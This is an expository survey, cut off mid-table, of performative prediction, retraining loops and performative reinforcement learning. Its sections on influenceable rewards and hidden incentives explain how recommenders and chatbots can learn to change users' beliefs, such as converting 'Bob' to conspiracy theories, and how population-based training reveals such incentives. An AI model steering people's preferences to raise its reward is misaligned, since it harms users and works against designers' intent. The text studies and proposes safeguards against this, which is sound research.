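A self-confirming belief lasts because nobody takes the action that would show it to be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study learners who can stay wrong even if they try every action repeatedly, because the truth is not among the possibilities they consider. Statisticians call such a learner's model misspecified. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner acts optimally given her beliefs, and she believes only in the possibilities that best fit the outcomes of her own actions.

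"Best fit" here means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of an outcome's true probability divided by the probability the candidate assigns to it, averaged over outcomes as often as they occur. A candidate that is exactly right has a divergence of zero. The average weights each action by how often the learner takes it, so errors about actions she never takes don't increase a candidate's divergence. This measure follows from Bayes' rule, because if one candidate's divergence exceeds another's by k, the odds against it grow by a factor of roughly e^(kt) after t observations. The learner therefore becomes certain of the candidate with the smallest divergence, even if that candidate is badly wrong.

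In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, gives praise or criticism, and then watches the student again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of her feedback. She ignores regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If she praises every above-average performance and criticizes the rest, the praised students do 0.8 worse the next time, on average, and the criticized ones do 0.8 better. She concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it.

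So she begins to criticize good performances too, although insincere feedback damages her reputation in proportion to how far the performance was from average. Suppose the damage is 1.81 times that distance, on the same scale as the students' performance. After the first round she criticizes everything below 0.88, then everything below 0.97, then 0.99, and the cutoff approaches 1. In the end she praises only the best 16 percent of performances, and her insincere criticism damages her reputation without improving the students' performance. She keeps giving both kinds of feedback, so more data would not help her. Esponda and Pouzo note that if her model had given less weight to the first performance, she would have learned from the same students that feedback has no effect.

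Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of learners with misspecified models settles, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Retraining has the same structure. Under log loss, the model with the lowest expected loss also has the smallest divergence from the data. A performatively stable model is then the best candidate for describing the data that its own use produces, but even the best candidate may describe that data poorly.

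### A stable point with the highest risk of all

The instructor went wrong because her model was too simple. Retraining can also end at the worst possible point when the engineers know the data exactly, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show with a small constructed loop. The model is a number θ between −1 and 1, and each record is a number z. With the constants γ and β from the convergence theorem both set to 1, the loss is

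ℓ(z; θ) = −θz + θ²/2

If the sensitivity ε is 0.75, deploying θ makes every record z equal to 0.75θ. During a refit, z stays fixed and the slope of the loss in θ is θ − z, so the loss is lowest at θ = z. Retraining therefore replaces θ with 0.75θ. The convergence theorem applies because ρ is 0.75, and the models shrink toward 0, the only stable model, from any starting point.

To find the performative risk, put z = 0.75θ into the loss:

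PR(θ) = −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ²

This is an upside-down bowl with its top at 0, so the stable model has the highest performative risk of all. The optimal models are −1 and 1, where the risk is −0.25. Engineers who start at one of them and keep retraining make things worse every round:

| Round | Model θ | Loss on the data it induces | Loss of the refitted model on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
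| 0 | 1.000 | −0.250 | −0.281 |
| 1 | 0.750 | −0.141 | −0.158 |
| 2 | 0.563 | −0.079 | −0.089 |
| 3 | 0.422 | −0.044 | −0.050 |
| 4 | 0.316 | −0.025 | −0.028 |

In each row, the refitted model looks better than the one in use. In round 0, the engineers expect the loss to fall from −0.250 to −0.281. When they deploy the new model, the data change and the loss rises to −0.141.

Rewriting the loss as ½(θ − z)² − ½z² shows why. The first part is an ordinary squared error. The second part depends only on the data, so it has no effect on which model the engineers choose during a refit. Refitting removes the squared error but also shrinks θ, which shrinks z, and this raises the loss by more than removing the error lowered it.

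The 2020 bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, 2Lε/γ, doesn't narrow down where the optimum is in this loop. L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data, which here is the largest size θ can have. That is 1, so the bound is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1 = 1.5. Every model between −1 and 1 is within 1 of the stable point, so the bound would hold wherever the optimum was. Allowing a wider range of models wouldn't make the bound more informative, because L grows with the range. If θ could lie anywhere from −10 to 10, the bound would be 15, the optimal models would be 10 from the stable point, and the stable model's risk would be 25 above theirs.

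For other values of ε, the performative risk is (0.5 − ε)θ². The stable model is therefore the best one if ε is below 0.5 and the worst if ε is above 0.5, while retraining converges to it for any ε below 1. Miller and colleagues show more generally that if ε is below γ/2β, half the limit for convergence, and the data respond to the model in a suitably regular way, the performative risk is convex. Engineers can then look for the optimum by repeatedly adjusting the model in whichever direction lowers the risk.

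### Learning and steering

Two different things happen when engineers replace one model with another. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of the model θ on data D, and φ for the model now in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a candidate θ as follows:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the candidate's loss on today's data, which engineers lower by learning. The bracket is the change in loss from steering, which means moving the data. In round 0 of the table, the first term is −0.281 and the bracket is +0.141. Learning lowers the loss by 0.031, and unintended steering raises it by more than four times that amount.

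The loss in that example is unusual, but Perdomo finds the same problem with a plain squared error. An event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will see the event happen half the time. These forecasts don't help to tell one case from another, and their average squared error is 0.25, almost the highest possible here. Always forecasting 0 would make the event happen 1 percent of the time, and always forecasting 1 would make it happen 99 percent of the time, with an error of 0.01 in either case. Yet the random forecasts pass every statistical test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, and they are performatively stable to within a tiny margin. Someone looking at the data might well conclude that the forecaster is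 excellent and has no influence on events.

So the optimal forecaster steers events until their outcomes are almost certain, and the squared error is equally low whether an event almost always happens or almost never does. If the event is a pupil graduating, a school system where 1 percent of pupils graduate scores exactly as well as one where 99 percent do, and both score far better than one where half do. A performatively optimal model can therefore be further from what its designers wanted than a stable one.

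The obvious response to Miller and colleagues' loop is to stop retraining blindly and minimize the performative risk directly, but a method that does this also searches for gains from steering. Plain retraining doesn't, because it treats the data as fixed, although it may steer by accident. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning what a digital platform's consumers prefer from steering their consumption toward whatever suits the platform's objectives. Engineers could add the outcome itself to the loss, for example by counting each graduation as a gain, but then someone has to decide which outcomes are good.

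### Correct predictions of the wrong thing

A loop can also settle with every prediction correct and still mislead its designers. In the video example from the theory of retraining, each predicted minute added the same amount of watching for any video. Hardt also treats the case where this feedback differs from one item to another. The average outcome for item x is

s(x) + β(x) × prediction

where s(x) is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, and β(x) is the strength of the feedback. (This β is unrelated to the smoothness constant above.) A prediction p is stable if p = s(x) + β(x)p, which gives

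p = s(x) / (1 − β(x))

Two videos of equal quality (s = 1) can have different feedback. The first has a feedback of 0.5, perhaps because its viewers mostly search for it by name. The second has a feedback of 0.8, because people watch it mainly when it is at the top of the screen. Starting from zero, the predictions for the first video are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. Those for the second are 0, 1, 1.8, 2.44 and so on, approaching 5. Both final predictions are correct, but a platform that treats them as measures of quality will rate the second video two and a half times as high as the first. It would also rate the second video above one with a quality of 2 and a feedback of 0.5, whose prediction would settle at 4.

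Here the first guesses don't affect where the predictions settle. If the platform reset both predictions to zero and started again, they would return to 2 and 5. In the app with three places on its screen, by contrast, the predictions for equally good videos ended up far apart because the first guesses differed.

Hardt's main result is more reassuring. If the feedback is the same for every item, each stable prediction is the same multiple of the item's quality, so the platform ranks items correctly even though the predictions are off. Hardt proves that, with a suitable penalty on large predictions, retraining recovers this ranking even when the feedback is much stronger than the signal. For example, if clicks depend 90 percent on where the platform displays an item and 10 percent on the item's quality, retraining still eventually orders items by quality. The result is less reassuring for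 a platform where placement helps some kinds of content much more than others, which is closer to the case of the two videos.

### Protection or echo chamber?

According to Miller and colleagues, researchers first became interested in stable models mainly because engineers who reach one can stop retraining. The alternatives to stability can be worse, as with the clinic whose predictions jump between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, or the watch-time predictions that grow without limit.

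The echo-chamber comparison, which Miller and colleagues also use, illustrates the opposite danger, that engineers stop at a bad model because nothing in its data shows that it is bad.

Both views are correct, and which one matters more depends on how strongly people respond to the model. Engineers lose little by stopping at a stable point if the response is weak, but they may lose a great deal if it is strong, and stability makes the loss harder to notice. The clinic's staff would soon ask why the predictions keep flipping, but the radiotherapy centre gets the same model with good accuracy from every refit, so it has no obvious reason to look further.

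## Theory of reinforcement learning: agents that change their own environment

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions, such as which video to show next or when a car should brake, and learns by trial and error from the rewards that follow. Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. For a video app, the state could be what a visitor has watched so far, and the actions could be the videos available to show next. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward rule gives a number for each step, such as the minutes watched.

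A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Its value is the expected total reward, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. (This γ is unrelated to the curvature constant in the theory of retraining.) If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

Reinforcement learning agents can plan for how their actions change the state of their environment, but the standard model assumes that the transition and reward rules stay the same whatever policy the agent uses. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, describes a case where the rules depend on the policy. Suppose an autonomous car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each morning. Other drivers can't tell which it picked, so they treat the car the same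 way every day, and the careful days turn out better. The manufacturer then makes every car drive carefully. Drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them, so journeys take longer and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit.

### The best policy for the environment it creates

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models environments whose reward and transition rules depend on the deployed policy. M(π) is the environment that results from deploying policy π, and V(π′, M(π)) is the value of policy π′ in that environment. A policy π is performatively stable if no π′ has a higher V(π′, M(π)), so no other policy does better in the environment π creates. A policy is performatively optimal if it has the highest V(π, M(π)) when each policy is evaluated in the environment it creates.

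The two can be far apart. Bell and colleagues relate the car's situation to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, and their numbers for the puzzle also work for driving. Let p be the probability that the car drives assertively. Other drivers give way more often to a car that they know to be assertive, so an assertive manoeuvre earns 10p on average. A careful manoeuvre earns 10p + 5, because the car benefits from the same reputation and takes less risk. The average reward is

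p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The careful manoeuvre earns 5 more than the assertive one whatever p is, so the only stable policy is to be careful every time. That policy earns 5, while the optimal policy, which is to be assertive every time, earns 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that a large class of agents can't learn the optimal policy here. These agents estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If such an agent settles on a policy, and its estimates are accurate for that policy, then the policy must be stable. Assertive driving isn't stable, because an assertive car that occasionally tried a careful manoeuvre would get a higher reward for it and drift toward careful driving.

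A stable policy exists whenever the environment responds to the policy without jumps, but an agent may still fail to settle on one. In another old puzzle, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. The only stable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also optimal. A common type of agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, except in a small and shrinking share of random trials, so it never gives the two cities equal probability and can't converge.

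### When retraining a policy settles

Engineers can retrain a policy as they would a prediction model, each time computing the best policy for the environment that the previous policy created. But the best policy can change abruptly. If two actions earn almost the same reward, a tiny change in reward can switch the best policy from always taking one to always taking the other.

Mandal and colleagues smooth out these switches with a penalty. They describe a policy by d(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted like later rewards. At each round the engineers maximize

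sum of d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) × sum of d(s, a)²

where r is the current reward rule and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours policies that spread their visits evenly, and it gives the objective the curvature that the 2020 theorem on retraining needed. That theorem doesn't carry over directly, because the transition rule determines which visit counts are possible, so the set of options moves from round to round. Mandal and colleagues get around this by solving an equivalent problem (the dual) whose set of options stays put.

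Their theorem also limits how strongly the environment responds. For each unit of change in the visit counts, the rewards may change by at most εᵣ and the transition probabilities by at most εₚ. With S states, retraining converges to the stable policy for the penalized objective if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴

Engineers can always raise λ enough to meet this condition, and the theorem then guarantees that the agent settles, but its reward may have almost no effect on where it spends its time. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must be above about 2 million. If there are two actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards can then shift the chosen visit counts by only a few millionths, out of a total of 10.

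Much weaker penalties can be enough in practice for retraining to settle. Mandal and colleagues simulated a learner that steered a figure across a grid, while followers could override its moves in response to its latest policy. With λ at 1, retraining settled when the followers responded gradually but not when they responded very sharply. If λ was too small, retraining did not settle even when the followers responded gradually.

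Later work relaxed other assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2024) extended the convergence result to environments with very many states, provided that a limited number of features describes them. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) allowed an attacker to corrupt a fraction of the data. Its method still gets close to a stable policy, with an error proportional to the square root of that fraction. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) studied several agents in one environment and proved that a stable combination of policies exists in a certain class of games if the environment's response is limited.

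### Local and global stability

In supervised learning, a random mixture of models can be stable however the environment responds. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the same is true of policies, and found that it depends on which rivals the mixture has to withstand. The agent draws a policy from the mixture at the start of each run, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. (This wouldn't fit drivers who know only how a fleet of cars behaves on average.)

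A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the mixture creates. Local stability is a weaker test. It adds up the gains from changing the agent's choice in each state, weighted by how often the deployed policies visit that state, and assumes that the agent then acts as before. It therefore misses gains that require several changes at once. A single policy that is locally stable is at a stationary point, which may be a maximum but need not be.

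Mandal proves that a simple method reaches local stability in any environment, even one that responds with jumps. After each deployment, the method raises the probability of actions that earned more, making larger adjustments in states the agent visits more often. The mixture gives equal weight to every policy deployed so far. In the earlier example with 10 states and two actions, the method needs about 35,000 deployments to guarantee a local gap of at most 1, where the highest possible value is 10.

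Global stability can be impossible. Mandal shows this with the survival chain, an environment that the AI model Fable 5 generated. In a simple version, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each of two stages. One action is safe, and the other ends the run with no reward. An agent that gets through both stages earns 1 per step from then on. The safe action is the same at both stages, and it is whichever action gives the deployed policy the lower chance of survival.

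Suppose the mixture contains two policies. One plays action 1 with probability 51 percent at each stage, and the other plays action 2 with probability 51 percent. Whichever policy the agent draws, the action that the policy favours is unsafe, so it survives with probability 0.49², or 24.0 percent. Compare this with what two alternatives would have achieved in the same runs:

| Behaviour | Average chance of survival |
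|---|---|
| The mixture | 24.0% |
| Action 1 at the first stage, no change at the second | 24.5% |
| Action 1 at both stages | 50.0% |

The gain from changing one stage vanishes as the two policies get closer to 50–50, because playing action 1 at the first stage is of little use to an agent that then plays action 2 half the time. The mixture can therefore be arbitrarily close to local stability, even though the agent would still gain from changing both stages.

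No other mixture avoids the problem. In every run, either "always 1" or "always 2" is certain to survive, so at least one of them survives half the time or more on average. But if a deployed policy plays action 1 with probabilities y and z at the two stages, its chance of survival is the smaller of yz and (1 − y)(1 − z), which is never above 1/4. With γ = 0.9, survival is worth 8.1, so every mixture has a global gap of at least 2.

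The agent could not have collected the reward in this gap, because if the engineers deployed "always 1", action 2 would become the safe one and every run would fail. Flipping a coin at each stage is the best possible policy here. But from the engineers' logs, it will always look as if a consistent policy would have survived twice as often. If they recompute the best policy from those logs and deploy it, survival falls to zero. If they instead use a method that looks for improvements one state at a time, they find almost nothing to change. So whether the system appears settled may depend on how its engineers retrain it.

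Mandal also shows that global stability is partly recoverable if the transition rule always stays close to some fixed rule. Let ε_P be the largest distance it moves, measured by adding up the sizes of the changes in the probabilities of all next states. The rewards may respond in any way. A method similar to the one for local stability then reduces the global gap to about γε_P/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 9, while no policy can be worth more than 10. Bringing the bound below 1 would require transition probabilities that barely respond. Mandal proves that some gap is unavoidable when the agent can observe only a limited number of runs, but the proven minimum is about 0.01 in this example, so the smallest achievable gap could be anywhere between 0.01 and 9.

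### Searching for the optimal policy

All these methods look for stable policies, which can be poor, like the car's. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives a method that looks for the optimal policy instead. It compares slightly different policies, each in the environment that policy creates, and moves in the direction that raises the value. In the car example the value is 5 + 5p, so the method would favour assertive driving.

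In general, a method like this can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be much better. Chen and Huang rule this out with several assumptions. The environment must respond to the policy gradually and smoothly, and the agent must visit every state with at least some minimum probability, whatever its policy. They also add to the reward a bonus for random behaviour, which must be large compared with the environment's response. The method then finds the policy that is optimal with the bonus included. If the bonus is large, this policy may be more random than the designers would like. If the transition rule responds too strongly to the policy, no bonus is large enough for the proof to work.

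*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) similarly adapts another standard learning method so that each update accounts for how the policy changes the environment. Like direct minimization of the performative risk, both methods may raise the value by steering the environment.

### When the agent can change its judges

In many systems the reward comes from people, through clicks, purchases or ratings, and an agent may be able to change how those people judge its actions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds this possibility to the standard model. Its dynamic-reward Markov decision process has the usual states s and actions a, plus cognitive states θ, which cover anything that affects a person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule gives the joint probability of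 the next state and the next cognitive state, so the agent's actions can change both. Each θ has its own reward rule R_θ, so a person may rate the same action differently after their cognitive state changes.

The model doesn't specify which θ to use to evaluate each step. If one policy is best under every θ that the person could reach, the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise, the designers have to choose which θ to use, even if they don't realize it.

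In one of the examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob doesn't believe the theories and rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates each further step at +100. If the system does nothing, he goes back to his original views. Suppose there are three steps and Bob originally rates doing nothing at 0.

| Whose judgement counts | Showing conspiracies at every step | Doing nothing |
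|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues roughly match these objectives to common training methods. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning counts clicks as they happen, so it uses the person's judgement at each step, as in the first row. The third row resembles the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. In both rows, influencing Bob earns the system more reward than leaving him alone, even though nobody told it to change his mind.

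The second row resembles a method in which developers first learn a model of what a person wants and then train the agent to satisfy that model. This seems to protect Bob only because he starts out unconvinced. If the developers learn the model after he has become a believer, the best policy is to show him conspiracies forever. If he returned to his original views, the system would convert him again. Retraining wouldn't necessarily help, because Bob, as a believer, would again ask for conspiracies. Bob believing in conspiracies while the system shows them to him is therefore an attracting fixed point. There is another in which Bob stays a sceptic and the system leaves him alone. Bob's views when the developers learn the model determine which one they reach, as the first guesses did for the video app.

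An assistant that maximizes reward according to a person's original judgement can still have a reason to influence them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. The assistant encourages him to become one. He hates the life and rates every step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

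Another possible safeguard is to limit how far ahead the agent looks. If each step is scored by Bob's judgement at that step, influencing him yields a net reward of −100 over one step and zero over two, so the agent gains from it only by looking at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where nothing is random, the person can judge in two ways, and the change is permanent. If the average reward per step after influencing the person is higher than the best possible average without doing so, influence is optimal for any agent that looks far enough ahead.

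But a short horizon can also encourage influence. An exaggerated headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust later recommendations less. An agent that considers only the next click will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it, so no single horizon is safe for both Bob and the reader.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This would allow a tutor to change a pupil in ways that the pupil approves of both before and after. For Bob, it permits only doing nothing. They assume that the designers know exactly how people judge and how their judgement changes, so better measurement alone wouldn't solve the problem.

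*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that designers must decide which of a person's changing preferences count before they can decide what an AI system should do. It argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers need a way to judge it. That is plausible for tutors and therapists, whose job is to change people. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone may not distinguish good influence from bad. The numbers in Bob's example could also describe someone who dislikes a new activity at first and is later glad they took it up.

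### Ignoring influence or exploiting it

In the car example, an agent that treats other drivers' behaviour as fixed settles on careful driving and gets a reward of 5, when it could get 10. If the agent takes its influence on them into account, it finds the better policy. But the same kind of reasoning would lead a recommender to turn Bob into a believer.

The first problem, settling in a poor stable point, arises only if the environment responds to the policy itself in a way the agent doesn't model, and the agent converges with accurate estimates of what each action earns. Even then, the stable policy may be a good one. Bell and colleagues mention rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, where some agents of this type learn to play each move a third of the time, which is optimal. They also expect most real environments to respond only partly to an agent's policy,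 which would make the loss smaller than in their examples.

The second problem, that an agent can have a reason to steer people, arises under different conditions. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives the basic condition using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to control something, such as a user's opinions, only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action to the opinions and on to the reward. The influence must also increase the reward within the agent's horizon, and the agent has to discover this during training. Whether learners do so in practice has to be tested by experiment. For steering to be harmful, the reward must also favour outcomes that the designers wouldn't choose. They might, for example, be happy for a more assertive car to make other drivers give way.

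*Agent Incentives* suggests cutting the path by rewarding a recommender for the clicks it would get according to a model of users' original opinions. The recommender is still rewarded for offering content that people want, but no longer for changing their opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes this to any "delicate" part of the environment, meaning one that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Its method calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action.

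This approach also assumes that the delicate part is robust against side effects, which Farquhar and colleagues say earlier proposals had overlooked. They compare a robust part to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. If people's political beliefs are robust in this way, an agent with no reason to change them will probably do little harm. Otherwise, it may still change them systematically while pursuing something else. Its objective gives it no reason to stop, and the beliefs may settle somewhere that nobody chose. Farquhar and colleagues note that observed harm can show that a system is not robust, but that proving robustness is an open problem.

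One system can have both problems. Suppose a video app plans a month of recommendations for each visitor. The plan accounts for how each video will change the visitor's tastes, so the best plan may involve changing them. At the end of the month, the engineers compute a new policy from the latest records, treating visitors' habits as fixed even though visitors will respond to the new policy too.

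## Simulations with one learner: recommendation and policing

A learner can benefit from changing its environment and still never discover this during training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small simulations to find out which training methods lead to the discovery. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A crash-prediction program trained on summer data undergoes an ordinary shift when it meets snowy roads, because the snow would have come anyway. If the program warns drivers and they brake in time, its later records contain fewer crashes, which is a welcome auto-induced shift. A less welcome one occurs when a news site gets better at predicting clicks because it has driven away the readers who were hard to predict.

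### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden from that learner. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

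On the news site, there is an incentive to drive readers away if some types of reader are easier to predict than others. Training that accounts for only the current click may hide this incentive from the learner. The engineers may reveal it if they start comparing several versions of the learner and keeping the most accurate. Even then, the learner might not pursue it, for example because working out which articles drive people away is too hard.

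Engineers who see a learner behaving well therefore can't tell whether the incentive is absent or only hidden, and a routine change to the training method may reveal it. Hiding an incentive to change people's preferences differs from penalizing such changes, which a later section covers. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive, because a penalty would also apply when people change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

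### Two unit tests

In programming, a unit test is a small check of a single property. Krueger and colleagues wrote two, each with an intended way to do well and another that works by changing the environment.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the intended answer is to predict zero for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first is exactly zero if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, and otherwise has a variance of σ². A learner can therefore make the first number perfectly predictable at the next step by making a worse prediction for the second number now. If σ is 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2, while always predicting just above 0.5 for the second number gives about 1.25. The learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts above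 0.5 for the second number.

In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues use a myopic learner, meaning they set the discount factor to 0 so that training should count only the current reward. Such an agent should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates, because it is then giving up reward now to improve the environment later, as a recommender would if it spent time changing a user's tastes.

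### An outer loop that rewards patience

The plain learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes learning systems by training many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, an outer loop scores the learners, replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With this outer loop, the same learners often failed, even though the loss and the reward stayed the same.

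One reason is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale. It scores each agent on the last step of the interval, and an agent that cooperated just before that step gets a higher score. Failures were more common in large populations, where at least one learner is likely to find the profitable behaviour by chance. They were also more common with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy that behaviour. A different outer loop, which adjusted the agents to raise their total reward over T steps, also produced cooperation, but only when T was more than 1.

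Population-based training produced some cooperation even when T was 1 and the outer loop received only a single reward. An example similar to one from Krueger and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose five agents all cooperate, and then one begins to defect. It earns 0.5, so the outer loop overwrites a cooperator with a copy of it. At the next step, the copy earns 0.5 because it has taken over an environment where the previous move was to cooperate, while the original defector earns −0.5. One step later, both defectors earn −0.5 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop begins to overwrite defectors with cooperators. Within a few more steps, all five cooperate. The outer loop favours agents that cooperate now because they have usually cooperated before, which puts them in a better state.

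The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, here by averaging the rewards that followed it, and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the agent would learn to defect. But when an agent usually repeats its last move, it mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. The two estimates can then stay almost equal. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

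This result is fragile. The agent cooperated in only 10 of a larger set of 30 runs, and even those needed a special start. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one invented memory of a defection that had gone badly and set the previous move to "cooperate". Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. But the cooperation persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, although they did not prove that it would last forever. A discount factor of 0 therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour, which weakens the case for using a short horizon as a safeguard.

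### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. With N learners and N copies of the environment, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then raises the score of the rival that arrives next, not its own, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperators. If N is larger than T, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop acts.

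In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten agents with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time.

### A simulated news site

The third simulation modelled a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader visits, a small neural network chooses which article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on an article according to their interests. The reader type's loyalty then rises by 0.03 times its interest in the top article (or falls, if the interest is negative), and its interest in that kind of article rises slightly relative to its other interests. The first change represents people returning to sites they like, and the second represents the tendency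 to believe things after repeated exposure.

The chance that a given type visits next is proportional to e raised to the power of its loyalty. If a type's interest in the top article is 0.5, each visit adds 0.015 to its loyalty, so about 67 visits multiply its chance of visiting next by 2.7 relative to a type that hasn't visited. The extra visits raise its loyalty further. After a few hundred steps, the user base typically consisted of a single type.

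With 20 learners and an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps, predictions became accurate sooner, the user base changed faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. But the learners with the outer loop caused more change than those without it only when accuracy was above 60 percent, and caused less when it was below.

A publisher that watched only the accuracy would see a stable system that performed well, even though it had lost nine of its ten kinds of reader. Context swapping had no significant effect on the changes when the outer loop was running, and without the outer loop it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the site diverge, so a good recommendation in one may be a bad one in the next.

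Krueger and colleagues stress that they wrote the shift into the site's rules, so the shift itself is not a discovery. They found that the outer loop made a difference to learners facing the same rules, but only when the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

### Patrols and records

In the news simulation, an outer loop strengthened the feedback. Predictive policing shows how a loop can go wrong without an outer loop or an incentive to steer. A program uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Patrols record the crimes they find, and the program uses those records to send patrols back to the same places.

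*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the allocation of police patrols with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents one recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every morning, a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, they add a ball of that colour. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

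If the two districts have the same crime rate, the shares settle at a random point. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With 100 of each, the final share is almost always between 40 and 60 percent. Nothing pulls the share back after a disturbance, so these resting points are not attracting, and a run of luck early on has a permanent effect.

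Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime on 10 percent of days in district A and on 11 percent of days in district B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 percent. If B's current share is x, the next recorded crime comes from B with probability

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

This is larger than x for any share between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, for example, it is 0.524. B's share therefore tends to rise from any value in that range, so the share that would match the crime rates is not an equilibrium. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100 percent with probability 1.

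The proof concerns the long run, and here the long run is very long. If we ignore chance, B's records grow in proportion to A's records raised to the power 0.11/0.10 = 1.1. Starting from 100 records in each district, that gives:

| B's share of patrols | Total records needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 200 |
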